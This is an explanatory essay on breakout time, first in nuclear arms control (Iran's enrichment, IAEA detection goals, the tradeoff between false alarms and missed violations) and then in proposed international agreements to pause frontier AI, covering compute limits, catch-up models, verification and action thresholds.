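# Breakout time for AI, and whether false alarms or missed violations cost more

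## Breakout time in nuclear arms control and the two errors of verification

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, counted from when it starts to break its commitments. The term can also apply to any arms limit, as the time between the start of a violation and the violator gaining the capability that the agreement exists to prevent. Negotiators care about breakout time because it limits how much warning other governments get. If a state needs a year, they have at most a year to notice and stop it, while a week gives them effectively no warning.

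A body that monitors an agreement also has to interpret warnings correctly, and it can err in two ways. It can miss a violation, which includes finding one too late to matter, or it can raise a false alarm by accusing a party that is complying. Breakout time affects both errors, because a short one leaves little time to check a suspicion before acting on it.

### Working out a breakout time

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that makes a nuclear explosion possible. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5% U-235, and weapons use uranium with about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Iran enriches its uranium with gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to raise the share of U-235.

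The conventional figure for a bomb's worth of material comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of U-235, which is about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment.

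Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, thought the conventional figure far too high and repeated an earlier proposal to cut it by a factor of about eight. Breakout time is proportional to the amount of material needed, so this cut would shorten a breakout time of one year to about six weeks. But the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) argues that Iran would probably need the full quantity or more, because it has never built or tested a device and beginners waste material.

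Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU) and rate a centrifuge by the SWU it delivers in a year. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the IAEA, set out the figures for Iran as they stood in early 2015 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Starting from natural uranium, one significant quantity takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1, and each delivered between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At the upper figure:

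5,000 SWU ÷ (9,000 centrifuges × 1 SWU a year) ≈ 0.56 years, or between six and seven months.

At 0.75 SWU per machine, breakout time is nearly nine months, so modest uncertainty about the machines' performance changes the estimate by about two months.

Stocks matter even more, because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. The Arms Control Association notes that a state has done about 90% of the work of reaching weapons grade by the time its uranium is enriched to 20%. Heinonen calculated that Iran's existing stock of 3.5% enriched gas cut its breakout time from between six and seven months to three. If Iran also switched on another 9,000 or so idle IR-1 centrifuges, it could break out in four to six weeks.

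These figures assume that nothing goes wrong at the plant. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* points out that perfect performance is unlikely even without the foreign sabotage that has repeatedly disrupted Iran's programme. Analysts also have to guess how quickly Iran could rearrange its centrifuges for higher enrichment and how many would break in the process. Because of these uncertainties, published estimates are often worst cases.

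### How the 2015 Iran deal bought a year

American negotiators used this arithmetic to set a target for the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement between Iran and the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) records that Secretary of State John Kerry repeatedly promised the agreement would lengthen breakout time from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year".

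The deal limited Iran's enrichment capacity to 5,060 IR-1s for ten years. It also capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock at 300 kg of gas for fifteen years. The permitted machines would take just under twelve months to do 5,000 SWU of work at 1 SWU a year each, or about sixteen months at 0.75 SWU. The cap on the stock increased the work required by removing most of the head start that already enriched uranium would provide. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the weight of the gas, so 300 kg at 3.67% holds only some 7 kg of U-235, far short of 25 kg.

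The margin was thin, though, because at 1 SWU per machine, breakout time would be somewhat below a year even with only the permitted stock. Before the terms were final, Heinonen used press reports of 6,500 centrifuges to estimate seven to eight months with a 500 kg stock, and he wanted to know what parameters Washington had used. The American estimate drew on the IR-1's actual performance. According to a press report cited by the Arms Control Association, the United States had a cascade of IR-1s for testing its assumptions.

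| Date | What Iran had | Estimated breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of late 2013 took effect | Over 10,000 IR-1s running; about 200 kg of gas at 20% | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
| While Iran kept to the JCPOA | 5,060 IR-1s enriching; up to 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | About 12 months | Arms Control Association |
| June 2020 | Over 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced machines; 1,088 kg of uranium at 2–4.5% | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
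| May 2025 | A much larger stock, some of it at up to 60% | Probably under a week | Congressional Research Service |

The later rows follow the American withdrawal in 2018 and Iran's breaches from 2019 onwards. American and Israeli strikes in 2025 and 2026 have left Iran's capacity unclear. Even before the strikes, a return to the old limits would not have restored the full year of breakout time. The Congressional Research Service reports that State Department officials attributed this to what Iran had learned from running better centrifuges. Iran would keep that knowledge even if it put the machines back into storage.

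A falling breakout time is also weak evidence of intent, because it measures only what a state could do. Between 2019 and 2020 Iran's breakout time fell by half or more, yet Iran notified the IAEA of each step, and the State Department assessed that Tehran had not decided to build a weapon.

### Material, weapons and secret plants

These estimates cover only the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched gas for a bomb. It would then have to convert the gas into metal, machine a core, surround it with explosives that compress it evenly, and fit the result to a missile. Estimates of how long these steps would take vary widely. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, put them at a further 6 to 18 months. American intelligence at the time of the JCPOA thought they would take a year but that Iran could do them while it was enriching, so the whole process would take about a year.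 An Israeli assessment that leaked in 2020 allowed six months for the material and about two years for the bomb.

Analysts still have reasons to measure breakout time only up to the point where a state has enough material for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* describes producing the material as arguably the hardest and most resource-intensive step, and the later work as easier to hide. Once the uranium has left a monitored plant, inspectors have probably lost their best chance to detect a breakout. The same source also gives a reason to think the usual figure is too short, because a state is very unlikely to risk war for a single untested bomb, and each further bomb takes more material and time.

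The bigger gap in the estimates is covert breakout, which nuclear specialists often call a "sneak-out". A country attempting one uses undeclared facilities and relies on nobody finding them, whereas in an overt breakout it uses declared, monitored facilities and relies on speed. The one-year figure for the JCPOA covered only overt breakout, although the American government had assessed that Iran was more likely to take the covert route.

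A secret centrifuge plant can be small. Cochran, drawing on work by Marvin Miller, describes one with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, enough to produce 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium annually. It would occupy about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. Because the machines run under vacuum, leaks pull air in and very little uranium escapes for anyone to sample. A state could make the plant even smaller by feeding it low-enriched uranium from a declared site, a mixed route that Heinonen also considered. Heinonen described a third possibility, "creep-out", in which a state lets its stocks rise slightly above the limit and waits to see whether anyone objects.

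### How soon inspectors must find a diversion

The formal objective of IAEA safeguards is the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. In 1977 an advisory group gave figures for this phrase as provisional guidelines, not requirements. It makes sense to tie the detection deadline to the time a state would need to turn the missing material into bomb parts, and the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives figures for both periods. In the table, "direct-use" material can go into a weapon without further enrichment, and "irradiated" material is still in used reactor fuel.

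| Material | Time to make metal bomb components | Timeliness goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-use, unirradiated, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Direct-use, unirradiated, as oxides, other compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Direct-use, irradiated | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Indirect-use (low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium) | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume a state that already has the necessary workshops and has tested everything except the nuclear core. Where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it may accept longer target times for detection.

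Cochran thought the conversion time of 7–10 days for metal was reasonable, since by his estimate Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He thought other conversion times were too long, including the three weeks for compounds. In his view, a state with a declared plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel could divert the separated plutonium unnoticed, and would then need only the weeks allowed for compounds rather than the months allowed for irradiated fuel. He was puzzled by the goal of detecting a diversion within one month when a state can turn the material into components in ten days, because a violator could finish weeks before the detection deadline. He also thought a month was far too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff could not write their report and its Board of Governors could not refer the matter to the UN Security Council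 within that time. He added that, in practice, inspections were less frequent than the goals implied.

### Detection, response and "effective verification"

The complaint comes down to a condition on three lengths of time. An agreement gives useful warning only if

**detection time + response time < breakout time.**

Detection time runs from the start of the violation to a finding that others will act on. The IAEA's narrower usage leaves out the politics and ends detection time when safeguards activities detect the diversion. Response time runs from the finding to a countermeasure that works. Breakout time minus response time gives the response window, the latest moment at which a finding is still useful. For example, if breakout takes twelve months and sanctions need six to change the violator's course, even a solid finding comes too late after the sixth month.

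Heinonen estimated that a violation by Iran would take much longer to detect if Iran concealed it. If Iran did not try to hide a violation at a declared site, the IAEA would notice within perhaps two weeks, and its Board would need another week or two to act. If Iran did hide it, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which are traces of material that they wipe from surfaces and send to laboratories. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples, with Iran's explanations, would take at least another month. He estimated that this would leave other governments three or four months to act, which he called extremely short. A dispute over the agreement's meaning could use up many more months.

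If the inequality fails, the legal limit remains, but nobody can enforce it in time. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* argues that a state has, in effect, already acquired a nuclear weapons capability if it can produce the material faster than inspectors can detect it.

American officials reached much the same condition during the Cold War, in arguments over treaties with the Soviet Union. The preface to Krass's 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute concedes that no verification system can be certain to catch every violation, and asks what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, defined "effective verification" at Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles.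 He said that if an opponent exceeded the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively", and so deny the other side any benefit from it (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

Nitze's phrase about time expresses the inequality in words. His phrase about military significance separately defines which violations inspectors can safely miss. For example, under the INF Treaty, Soviet crews briefly parked some SS-20 missiles and launchers outside the boundaries of two sites where they were due to be destroyed. This breached the treaty, but Hafemeister judged it and the other listed violations militarily insignificant compared with the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union destroyed.

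The weakness of the standard is that small breaches can add up or serve as practice for larger ones. Secretary of State James Baker therefore added the criterion in 1992 that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), an agreement is effectively verifiable only if remedies also exist that can reverse the damage from a violation in good time.

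### Missed violations and false alarms

Nitze's definition deals with one kind of mistake. Setting what a party is really doing against what its accusers conclude brings out the other.

| | The party is complying | The party is violating |
|---|---|---|
| **Others accuse it** | False alarm (false positive) | Violation found, and useful if it falls within the response window |
| **Others do not accuse it** | Compliance correctly recognised | Missed violation (false negative) |

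A finding that arrives after the response window has closed belongs with the missed violations, because the violator gets what it wanted either way.

A dispute over Soviet nuclear tests shows how an honest reading of instruments can produce a false alarm. In 1987 six American agencies split evenly on whether the Soviet Union had probably tested above the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Analysts estimated the size of an explosion from its seismic waves and had to correct for geological differences between the Soviet and American test sites, but the correction they used was much too small. President Reagan charged a "likely" violation, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990 after measurements at the Soviet test site. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on testing in 1987, believed that politics had also shaped the original decision.

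With a fixed body of evidence, an inspector can reduce false alarms only by missing more violations, and vice versa. Evidence comes in degrees, so someone must decide how much of it justifies an accusation. In nuclear accounting, inspectors compare a plant's recorded stock with its measured stock, and the two almost never match exactly because every measurement has some error. The IAEA therefore chooses in advance how often it will tolerate a statistical alarm when nothing is missing, usually 5% of the time or less, to limit the number of discrepancies it must investigate. It also sets a probability of detection, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". An alarm at this stage leads to an investigation and not yet to an accusation, but the same tradeoff applies to the later decision to accuse.

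Suppose that the measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one-third of a significant quantity. If a state diverts nothing, the measured gap scatters around zero. If it diverts one significant quantity, the gap scatters around one. The two curves overlap, and the inspectors must choose the gap at which they raise the alarm:

| Gap that triggers the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing the diversion |
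|---|---|---|
| 0.55 of a significant quantity | 5% | 9% |
| 0.78 | 1% | 25% |
| 1.03 | 0.1% | 54% |

The measurements are the same in every row. An inspector who wants almost no false alarms misses the diversion more than half the time.

Better evidence can reduce both errors. If the inspectors in this example halve the measurement error and set the alarm threshold at half a significant quantity, the probability of each error falls to roughly one in 700. But inspectors cannot measure that precisely everywhere. At plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, Cochran put the ordinary accounting discrepancy at 0.5 to 1% of throughput. For a pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year, this is between half and one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, so their routine discrepancies could amount to several bombs' worth of plutonium. Accounting alone would then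 leave inspectors with a high risk of false alarms or missed violations, wherever they set the threshold.

Gathering evidence also uses up breakout time. The second round of samples in Heinonen's account protects Iran against a false accusation, but it takes a month or more out of the response window. That delay is probably acceptable if breakout takes a year, but if breakout takes two months, it could turn a correct suspicion into a missed violation. How much evidence to require before making an accusation therefore depends on how much harm each error would do, as well as on the quality of the measurements.

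*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws on the nuclear record for agreements about AI. But applying breakout time to AI requires specifying which capability corresponds to a bomb's worth of uranium, which resource corresponds to centrifuge capacity, and how long a violator with that resource would need to reach that capability.

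## Breakout time applied to AI

Breakout time means the same for an agreement on AI as for one on nuclear weapons, except that the agreement aims to prevent some level of AI capability. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term for the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. They also apply the term to individual steps, such as making a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100 or building a secret data centre, and list the length of each step as an open research question. No agreement limiting frontier AI appears to be in force, so every estimate in months comes from a model, a scenario or somebody's judgement.

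### Starting and stopping the clock

A breakout from the Iran deal would have begun when Iran diverted material or enriched it beyond the limit. An AI violation could begin with a hidden training run, hidden research or diverted chips, and inspectors may be able to see only some of these. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. If that is the only rule, breakout starts when an undeclared run starts. If the agreement also covers chips, breakout starts earlier, when the chips are diverted. Suppose a state spends eight months moving chips out of declared data centres and then four months training a model on them. Its breakout time under the broader agreement is twelve months, but inspectors who can recognise only a training run have just the last four months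 to find the violation.

The start of hidden research is probably the hardest to determine. A ban could cover work on more efficient algorithms, which a small team might do with far fewer chips than a frontier training run needs. Any improvement the team finds shortens the later run, so a violator could finish part of its breakout before doing anything a chip inspector would notice.

Parties that had paused their own AI development could respond to a violation by resuming it, which might preserve their lead but would not stop the violator's project. Barnett and Scher describe harsher responses, including cyberattacks, corrupting models and destroying data centres. Daley suggests tougher inspections or the loss of market access. He also warns that a system that finds a prohibited run only after the violator has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Bombing the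 data centre at that point would not remove the copies.

### Computing power as the measured input

Computing power, or compute, takes the place of enrichment work in these calculations. Barnett and Scher say governments could use chips as a point of control because large numbers of them are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and few companies supply them. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds that this supply chain is narrower than the one for centrifuges. Centrifuge parts generally have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it makes about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each.

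That concentration may not last. Muhammad Amir writes in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that within a year of tighter American chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. Making phone chips falls far short of building a large stock of AI chips, but it shows that controls on foreign supply can encourage domestic production.

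The rest of the nuclear calculation translates roughly as follows.

| Part of the calculation | Nuclear case | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Centrifuges | Chips, often counted in H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of one H100) |
| Work done | Separative work units | Computation spent on research and training |
| Head start | Uranium already enriched | Models already trained and algorithms already known |
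| Finish line | 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium | No agreed equivalent |

Just as the Iran deal limited both centrifuges and uranium, an AI agreement could limit both chips and models. The more capable the permitted models are, the fewer chips each party can safely hold. *AI Breakout Time* gives an example with invented numbers, in which a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have about the same breakout time as a pause that permits twice as many chips but nothing more capable than Anthropic's Fable 5.

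### Choosing the finish line

Estimates of AI breakout time can differ by years because they use different endpoints. The earliest is the permitted frontier, the most capable AI that the agreement allows anyone to have. A later one is the automation of AI research, after which progress might need few or no human researchers. The last is superintelligence, which Barnett and Scher describe as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities.

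*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a pause that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. In the model, if development continued at full speed instead, AI would surpass human scientists in every field 18 months later. The paper is a preprint dated November 2026, and Gan describes its numbers as an illustrative scenario rather than estimates of what any country can do.

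| Finish line | Violator six months behind the leader and learning mostly from it | Violator equal to the leader in capability and compute |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the permitted frontier | 12 months | Immediately |
| AI that surpasses human scientists in every field | About 48 months | 18 months |

Gan does not report the 48-month figure, but it follows from the paper's equations and parameters if the leader never restarts. The violator takes so long because its own research is slow and, once it is in front, it has nobody left to learn from. If the leader restarts after 36 months, as Gan schedules, it reaches the later finish line first, in month 39.6. So this violator's breakout time is one year if breakout means passing the frontier, but it never wins the race to the later finish line.

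The model does not extend to superintelligence and gives no figure for it. Even the 18-month figure is very uncertain. Gan cites forecasts for the same interval by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their medians range from 9 to 18 months, and their 90th percentiles, at the slow end, from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

*AI Breakout Time* discusses how much time an agreement should guarantee before someone could build AI that can improve itself without human help or help carry out a biological attack. The author believed that, at the pace of September 2026, fully autonomous self-improvement was one or two years away, but recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years, which would mean deleting some existing models. The target is long because the estimate is likely to be wrong. A pause designed for three years might allow only one, which the author thinks is enough for slow institutions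 to react, while a pause designed for one year might allow only four months. The author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In Gan's main calculation, one country, the leader, stops developing its AI while another, the follower, continues in secret. The calculation uses the earliest finish line, which is the capability at which the leader stopped. Breakout time is therefore the follower's catch-up time.

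The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month. The follower also picks up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share, *d*, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, the follower's monthly progress is *a* + *dG*. Diffusion contributes less as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to learn.

Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that rate until it reaches zero. Solving the equation gives a catch-up time of

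**T = (1/d) × ln(1 + u), where u = dG/a**

and ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity *u* compares the two sources of progress at the moment of the halt: if *u* is 4, diffusion is contributing four times as much as the follower's own research.

Neither *a* nor *d* is directly observable, but two other quantities are easier to guess. The first is the follower's lag in months before the halt. If it was keeping pace with the leader, this lag was *G*/(*a* + *dG*), the gap divided by its speed. The second is the catch-up time itself. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves an expression that contains only *u*:

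T ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Gan uses a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, so the ratio is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. The first formula then gives *d* = ln(4.9) ÷ 12, or about 0.13 a month. Each month, the follower therefore closes about 13% of the remaining gap through diffusion and another 3.4% of the original gap through its own research.

| Months after the halt | Share of the original gap remaining | Follower's speed (share of the original gap per month) |
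|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 59% | 11.2% |
| 6 | 31% | 7.5% |
| 9 | 12% | 5.0% |
| 12 | 0% | 3.4% |

The follower would have caught up in six months at its initial speed, but it needs twelve because most of that speed came from learning from the leader. A leader that pauses alone therefore has more time than its lead in months suggests, if the follower depends on it this heavily.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

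Now suppose both countries pause and comply at first. Neither advances, so the gap between their best models stays the same. But in Gan's scenario both countries keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles its pace. A follower that breaks out after a year of compliance has four times the compute it started with, so it can do its own research twice as fast. After two years, it can do its own research four times as fast as at the start.

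The constant-speed formula accounts for most of the drop in catch-up time. Doubling *a* cuts catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2, and quadrupling it cuts it to about 5.1. Gan's full simulation, in which research also speeds up while the follower is catching up, gives 8.61 months for a breakout that starts at month 12 of the pause and 5.74 months for one that starts at month 24. A slower takeoff hardly changes these times. If getting from automated engineering to superhuman science at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, catch-up time for a breakout that starts at month 24 is 5.80 months.

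The response window shrinks proportionally faster than breakout time, because response time does not fall with it. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, it has ten months to find a violation that begins on the first day of the pause, but less than four months to find one that begins two years later.

A fixed deadline for inspectors can therefore become useless as the pause goes on. Gan gives the example of an agreement that requires inspectors to detect violations within a year, which is adequate at the start of the pause. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met their deadline, but the follower passed the leader more than a month earlier. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time, an earlier restart date or further safeguards. Gan then calculates how much monitoring each side would pay for, using payoffs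 chosen for illustration.

### How far to trust the twelve months

Gan took one of the model's inputs, a catch-up time of twelve months at the start of the pause, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. That example also supplied the lead of four to eight months, and it offered both figures as judgements. The importance of diffusion follows from those two guesses. Diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress in the full simulation, but Gan did not measure this share. In the constant-speed version, the share would be 94% with a lead of four months and 58% with a lead of eight months.

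The assumed lead is plausible for China and the United States. In written testimony to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan put China's top models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. But the length of a lead is weak evidence of how quickly the follower could close it alone. Gan's baseline follower does as much research of its own as a country could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. That makes it a very weak rival, and the results change a great deal with a stronger one.

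| Follower, six months behind in every case | Catch-up time at the start | Breakout at month 12 | Breakout at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion supplies 81% of its initial progress (baseline) | 12.0 months | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| No diffusion; keeps pace through its own research | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| No diffusion; as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

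The follower in the last row catches up in less than six months because it makes the leader's last six months of progress with the leader's current compute, which is more than the leader had during those months. If the follower is China, the realistic case probably lies between the first row and the last, so twelve months looks like the high end of the range.

Two other simplifications work in opposite directions. Gan's follower starts from the same capability whether it breaks out on the first day or two years later, so the model leaves out any new algorithms that researchers devise or publish in the meantime. Including them would shrink the window faster. But Gan also lets the secret programme use the follower's normal research capacity, which grows with the country's compute. If inspectors can keep all new chips in audited data centres, a covert project would have only the compute it had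 managed to hide, and its catch-up time might hardly fall. The shrinking window therefore fits an overt breakout, in which a country seizes its declared data centres and uses everything in them, better than it fits a small covert one.

This distinction matters for Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* argues that letting compute grow is good during a coordinated slowdown, which seems to conflict with Gan's result. But the post considers the collapse of the deal a bigger risk than a covert project. It proposes putting measures in place beforehand that would make compute easier to limit after a collapse, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Gan's arithmetic applies most directly to an open collapse,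 since every chip installed during the pause would become available for the race. The plan therefore depends heavily on those measures working. Barnett and Scher propose the simpler remedy of lengthening breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip plants, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Treaty of 1922.

### What nuclear verification can teach

Governments can also protect the response window by finding violations sooner. Baker looked for lessons in three families of nuclear agreements: non-proliferation treaties, American–Soviet and American–Russian arms limits, and test bans. In each family, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. Inspections that concentrated on declared nuclear plants repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although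 all the weapons programmes behind the undeclared plants were discovered or ended before they produced a bomb. Iraq came close despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system considerably.

Baker then asked whether mechanisms built into specialised chips could allow similar verification of one AI activity, training models on very large numbers of those chips. The main obstacles all had nuclear precedents. Companies and governments would worry about exposing secrets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Inspections would cost money and interrupt work, but rough calculations put the direct cost at or below what states already accept for nuclear plants, as long as ordinary consumer chips can't be used to get round the rules. New inspectors would lack legal powers and precedents, but each of the strongest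 nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one.

Baker's conclusion depends on two preparations. Engineers must develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets, and governments must set up an incomplete initial system whose powers they can extend quickly when they have the political will. Baker also notes that states currently give AI security a fairly low priority, so they may refuse burdens they accepted for nuclear weapons.

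Later work suggests the first preparation is achievable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years of serious effort. That effort would involve installing purpose-built verification hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust to run confidential checks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices that enforce rules on the chips themselves. If these devices reported violations almost immediately, a violator might have only hours to complete a decisive action. That would deal with most overt breakouts, but the devices can report only on chips that carry them. The risk would shift to undeclared sites, where the early nuclear inspections failed.

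### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Amir argues that nuclear arms control is a good template for making rules about AI but a poor one for enforcing them, since nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. This is a fair description of a finished model, but inspectors can see more while a developer is making one. Daley points out that a training cluster of thousands of chips is an industrial installation that needs power, cooling and networking. But the same cluster can also serve customers, permitted research and military programmes, so inspectors who identify it still don't know whether anyone is breaking the rules.

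A more basic difference is that AI has no critical quantity. Experts disagree about how much uranium a bomb needs, but physics sets a fixed minimum, whereas nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement from MIRI, says that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and therefore argues for conservative limits. Developers can also make an existing model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem, with no new training run for inspectors to detect. For these reasons, Daley treats a limit on training compute as a warning indicator rather than a limit on capability.

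The amount of compute needed for a given capability also falls as algorithms improve. The MIRI draft estimates that the smallest cluster inspectors must monitor shrinks by a factor of three each year. If they started with clusters above 30,000 chips, they would have to cover clusters of 10,000 after a year and about 1,100 after three years to keep the same assurance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a cap on training compute is not a pause, even if it is below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep raising capability under the cap. Iran's better centrifuges had a similar effect on a smaller scale. *AI Breakout Time* therefore proposes that the limits be adjustable downwards. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority in charge would consider ordering the deletion of the most capable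 permitted model.

AI progress also speeds itself up, because a better model can speed up the research that produces its successor. *AI Breakout Time* contrasts this with uranium, where having half the material for a bomb does nothing to speed up production of the other half. This slightly overstates the difference, because enrichment also gets easier as it goes on, but enriched uranium does not improve the centrifuges. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the progress from automated engineering to superhuman science takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A limit set at the halfway point would therefore leave an equally matched rival only about three months from superhuman science.

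Finally, software can spread in ways that uranium cannot. Iran reduced its stock by shipping uranium abroad, and inspectors could weigh what was left. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them gets the whole head start at once. Inspectors could watch a company delete its weights, but they would struggle to prove that no other copy existed. Deletion also cannot set anyone back further than the best openly released model. Barnett and Scher judge that AI companies' security falls far short of what would keep out a determined state, and a follower that stole the leader's weights would catch up immediately. Ideas also spread without theft, though more slowly. In Gan's model, halving the rate of this diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3.

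## How the two costs set the evidence needed before acting

A government that suspects a violation has to decide whether to respond before it knows if one has occurred. How sure it should be before responding depends on what a false alarm and a missed violation would each cost.

### The action threshold

Let *F* be what the government loses by responding against a party that is complying, and *M* the loss it avoids by responding against a party that is violating. If the probability of a violation is *p*, the response has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F* and an expected benefit of *p* × *M*. The benefit exceeds the cost when

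**p > F ÷ (F + M).**

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of a violation above which a given response is better than waiting. The threshold is 50% if both errors cost the same, 10% if a missed violation costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and 90% if that ratio is reversed.

The rule is standard decision theory. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, states it using four values, one for each combination of cheating or complying and accusing or not accusing. *F* and *M* are each the difference between two of those values. Each response has its own threshold of evidence. Asking for an extra inspection does little harm if the other party turns out to be innocent, so a government can do it on weak evidence, but abandoning the agreement requires much stronger evidence.

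Gan's paper on AI pauses, the source of the catch-up model, also includes a game with numbers we can use in the rule. Two countries each choose whether to pause or advance their AI programmes, and each values the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not answer | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

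Gan builds these payoffs from assumptions about risk, control and cost. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, which they split equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoff when both pause is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan says the values of survival and control are not based on evidence.

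Gan's payoffs imply a threshold for acting, though Gan does not calculate it. Suppose the only possible response is to resume racing, and the accused country then races too. Against a complying rival, the accuser's payoff drops from 2.5 to 1.0, so the loss from a false alarm (*F*) is 1.5. Against a violator, it rises from 0.6 to 1.0, so the loss from a missed violation (*M*) is 0.4. The threshold is *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), or 1.5 ÷ 1.9, which is about 79%. Below that, a government with these payoffs should hold back even if it thinks a violation is more likely than not, because a race is nearly as bad for it as being left behind.

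This result depends almost entirely on the payoff for waiting while the rival advances. The table changes that number and keeps the others.

| Payoff for waiting while the rival advances | *M* | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (Gan's value) | 0.4 | 79% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| −5 | 6 | 20% |
| −20 | 21 | 7% |

Two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to act, because they expect different harm from a rival's breakout. Someone who thinks it would mean permanent subjugation or extinction will choose a number near the bottom of the table, while someone who expects a few bad months will choose one near the top.

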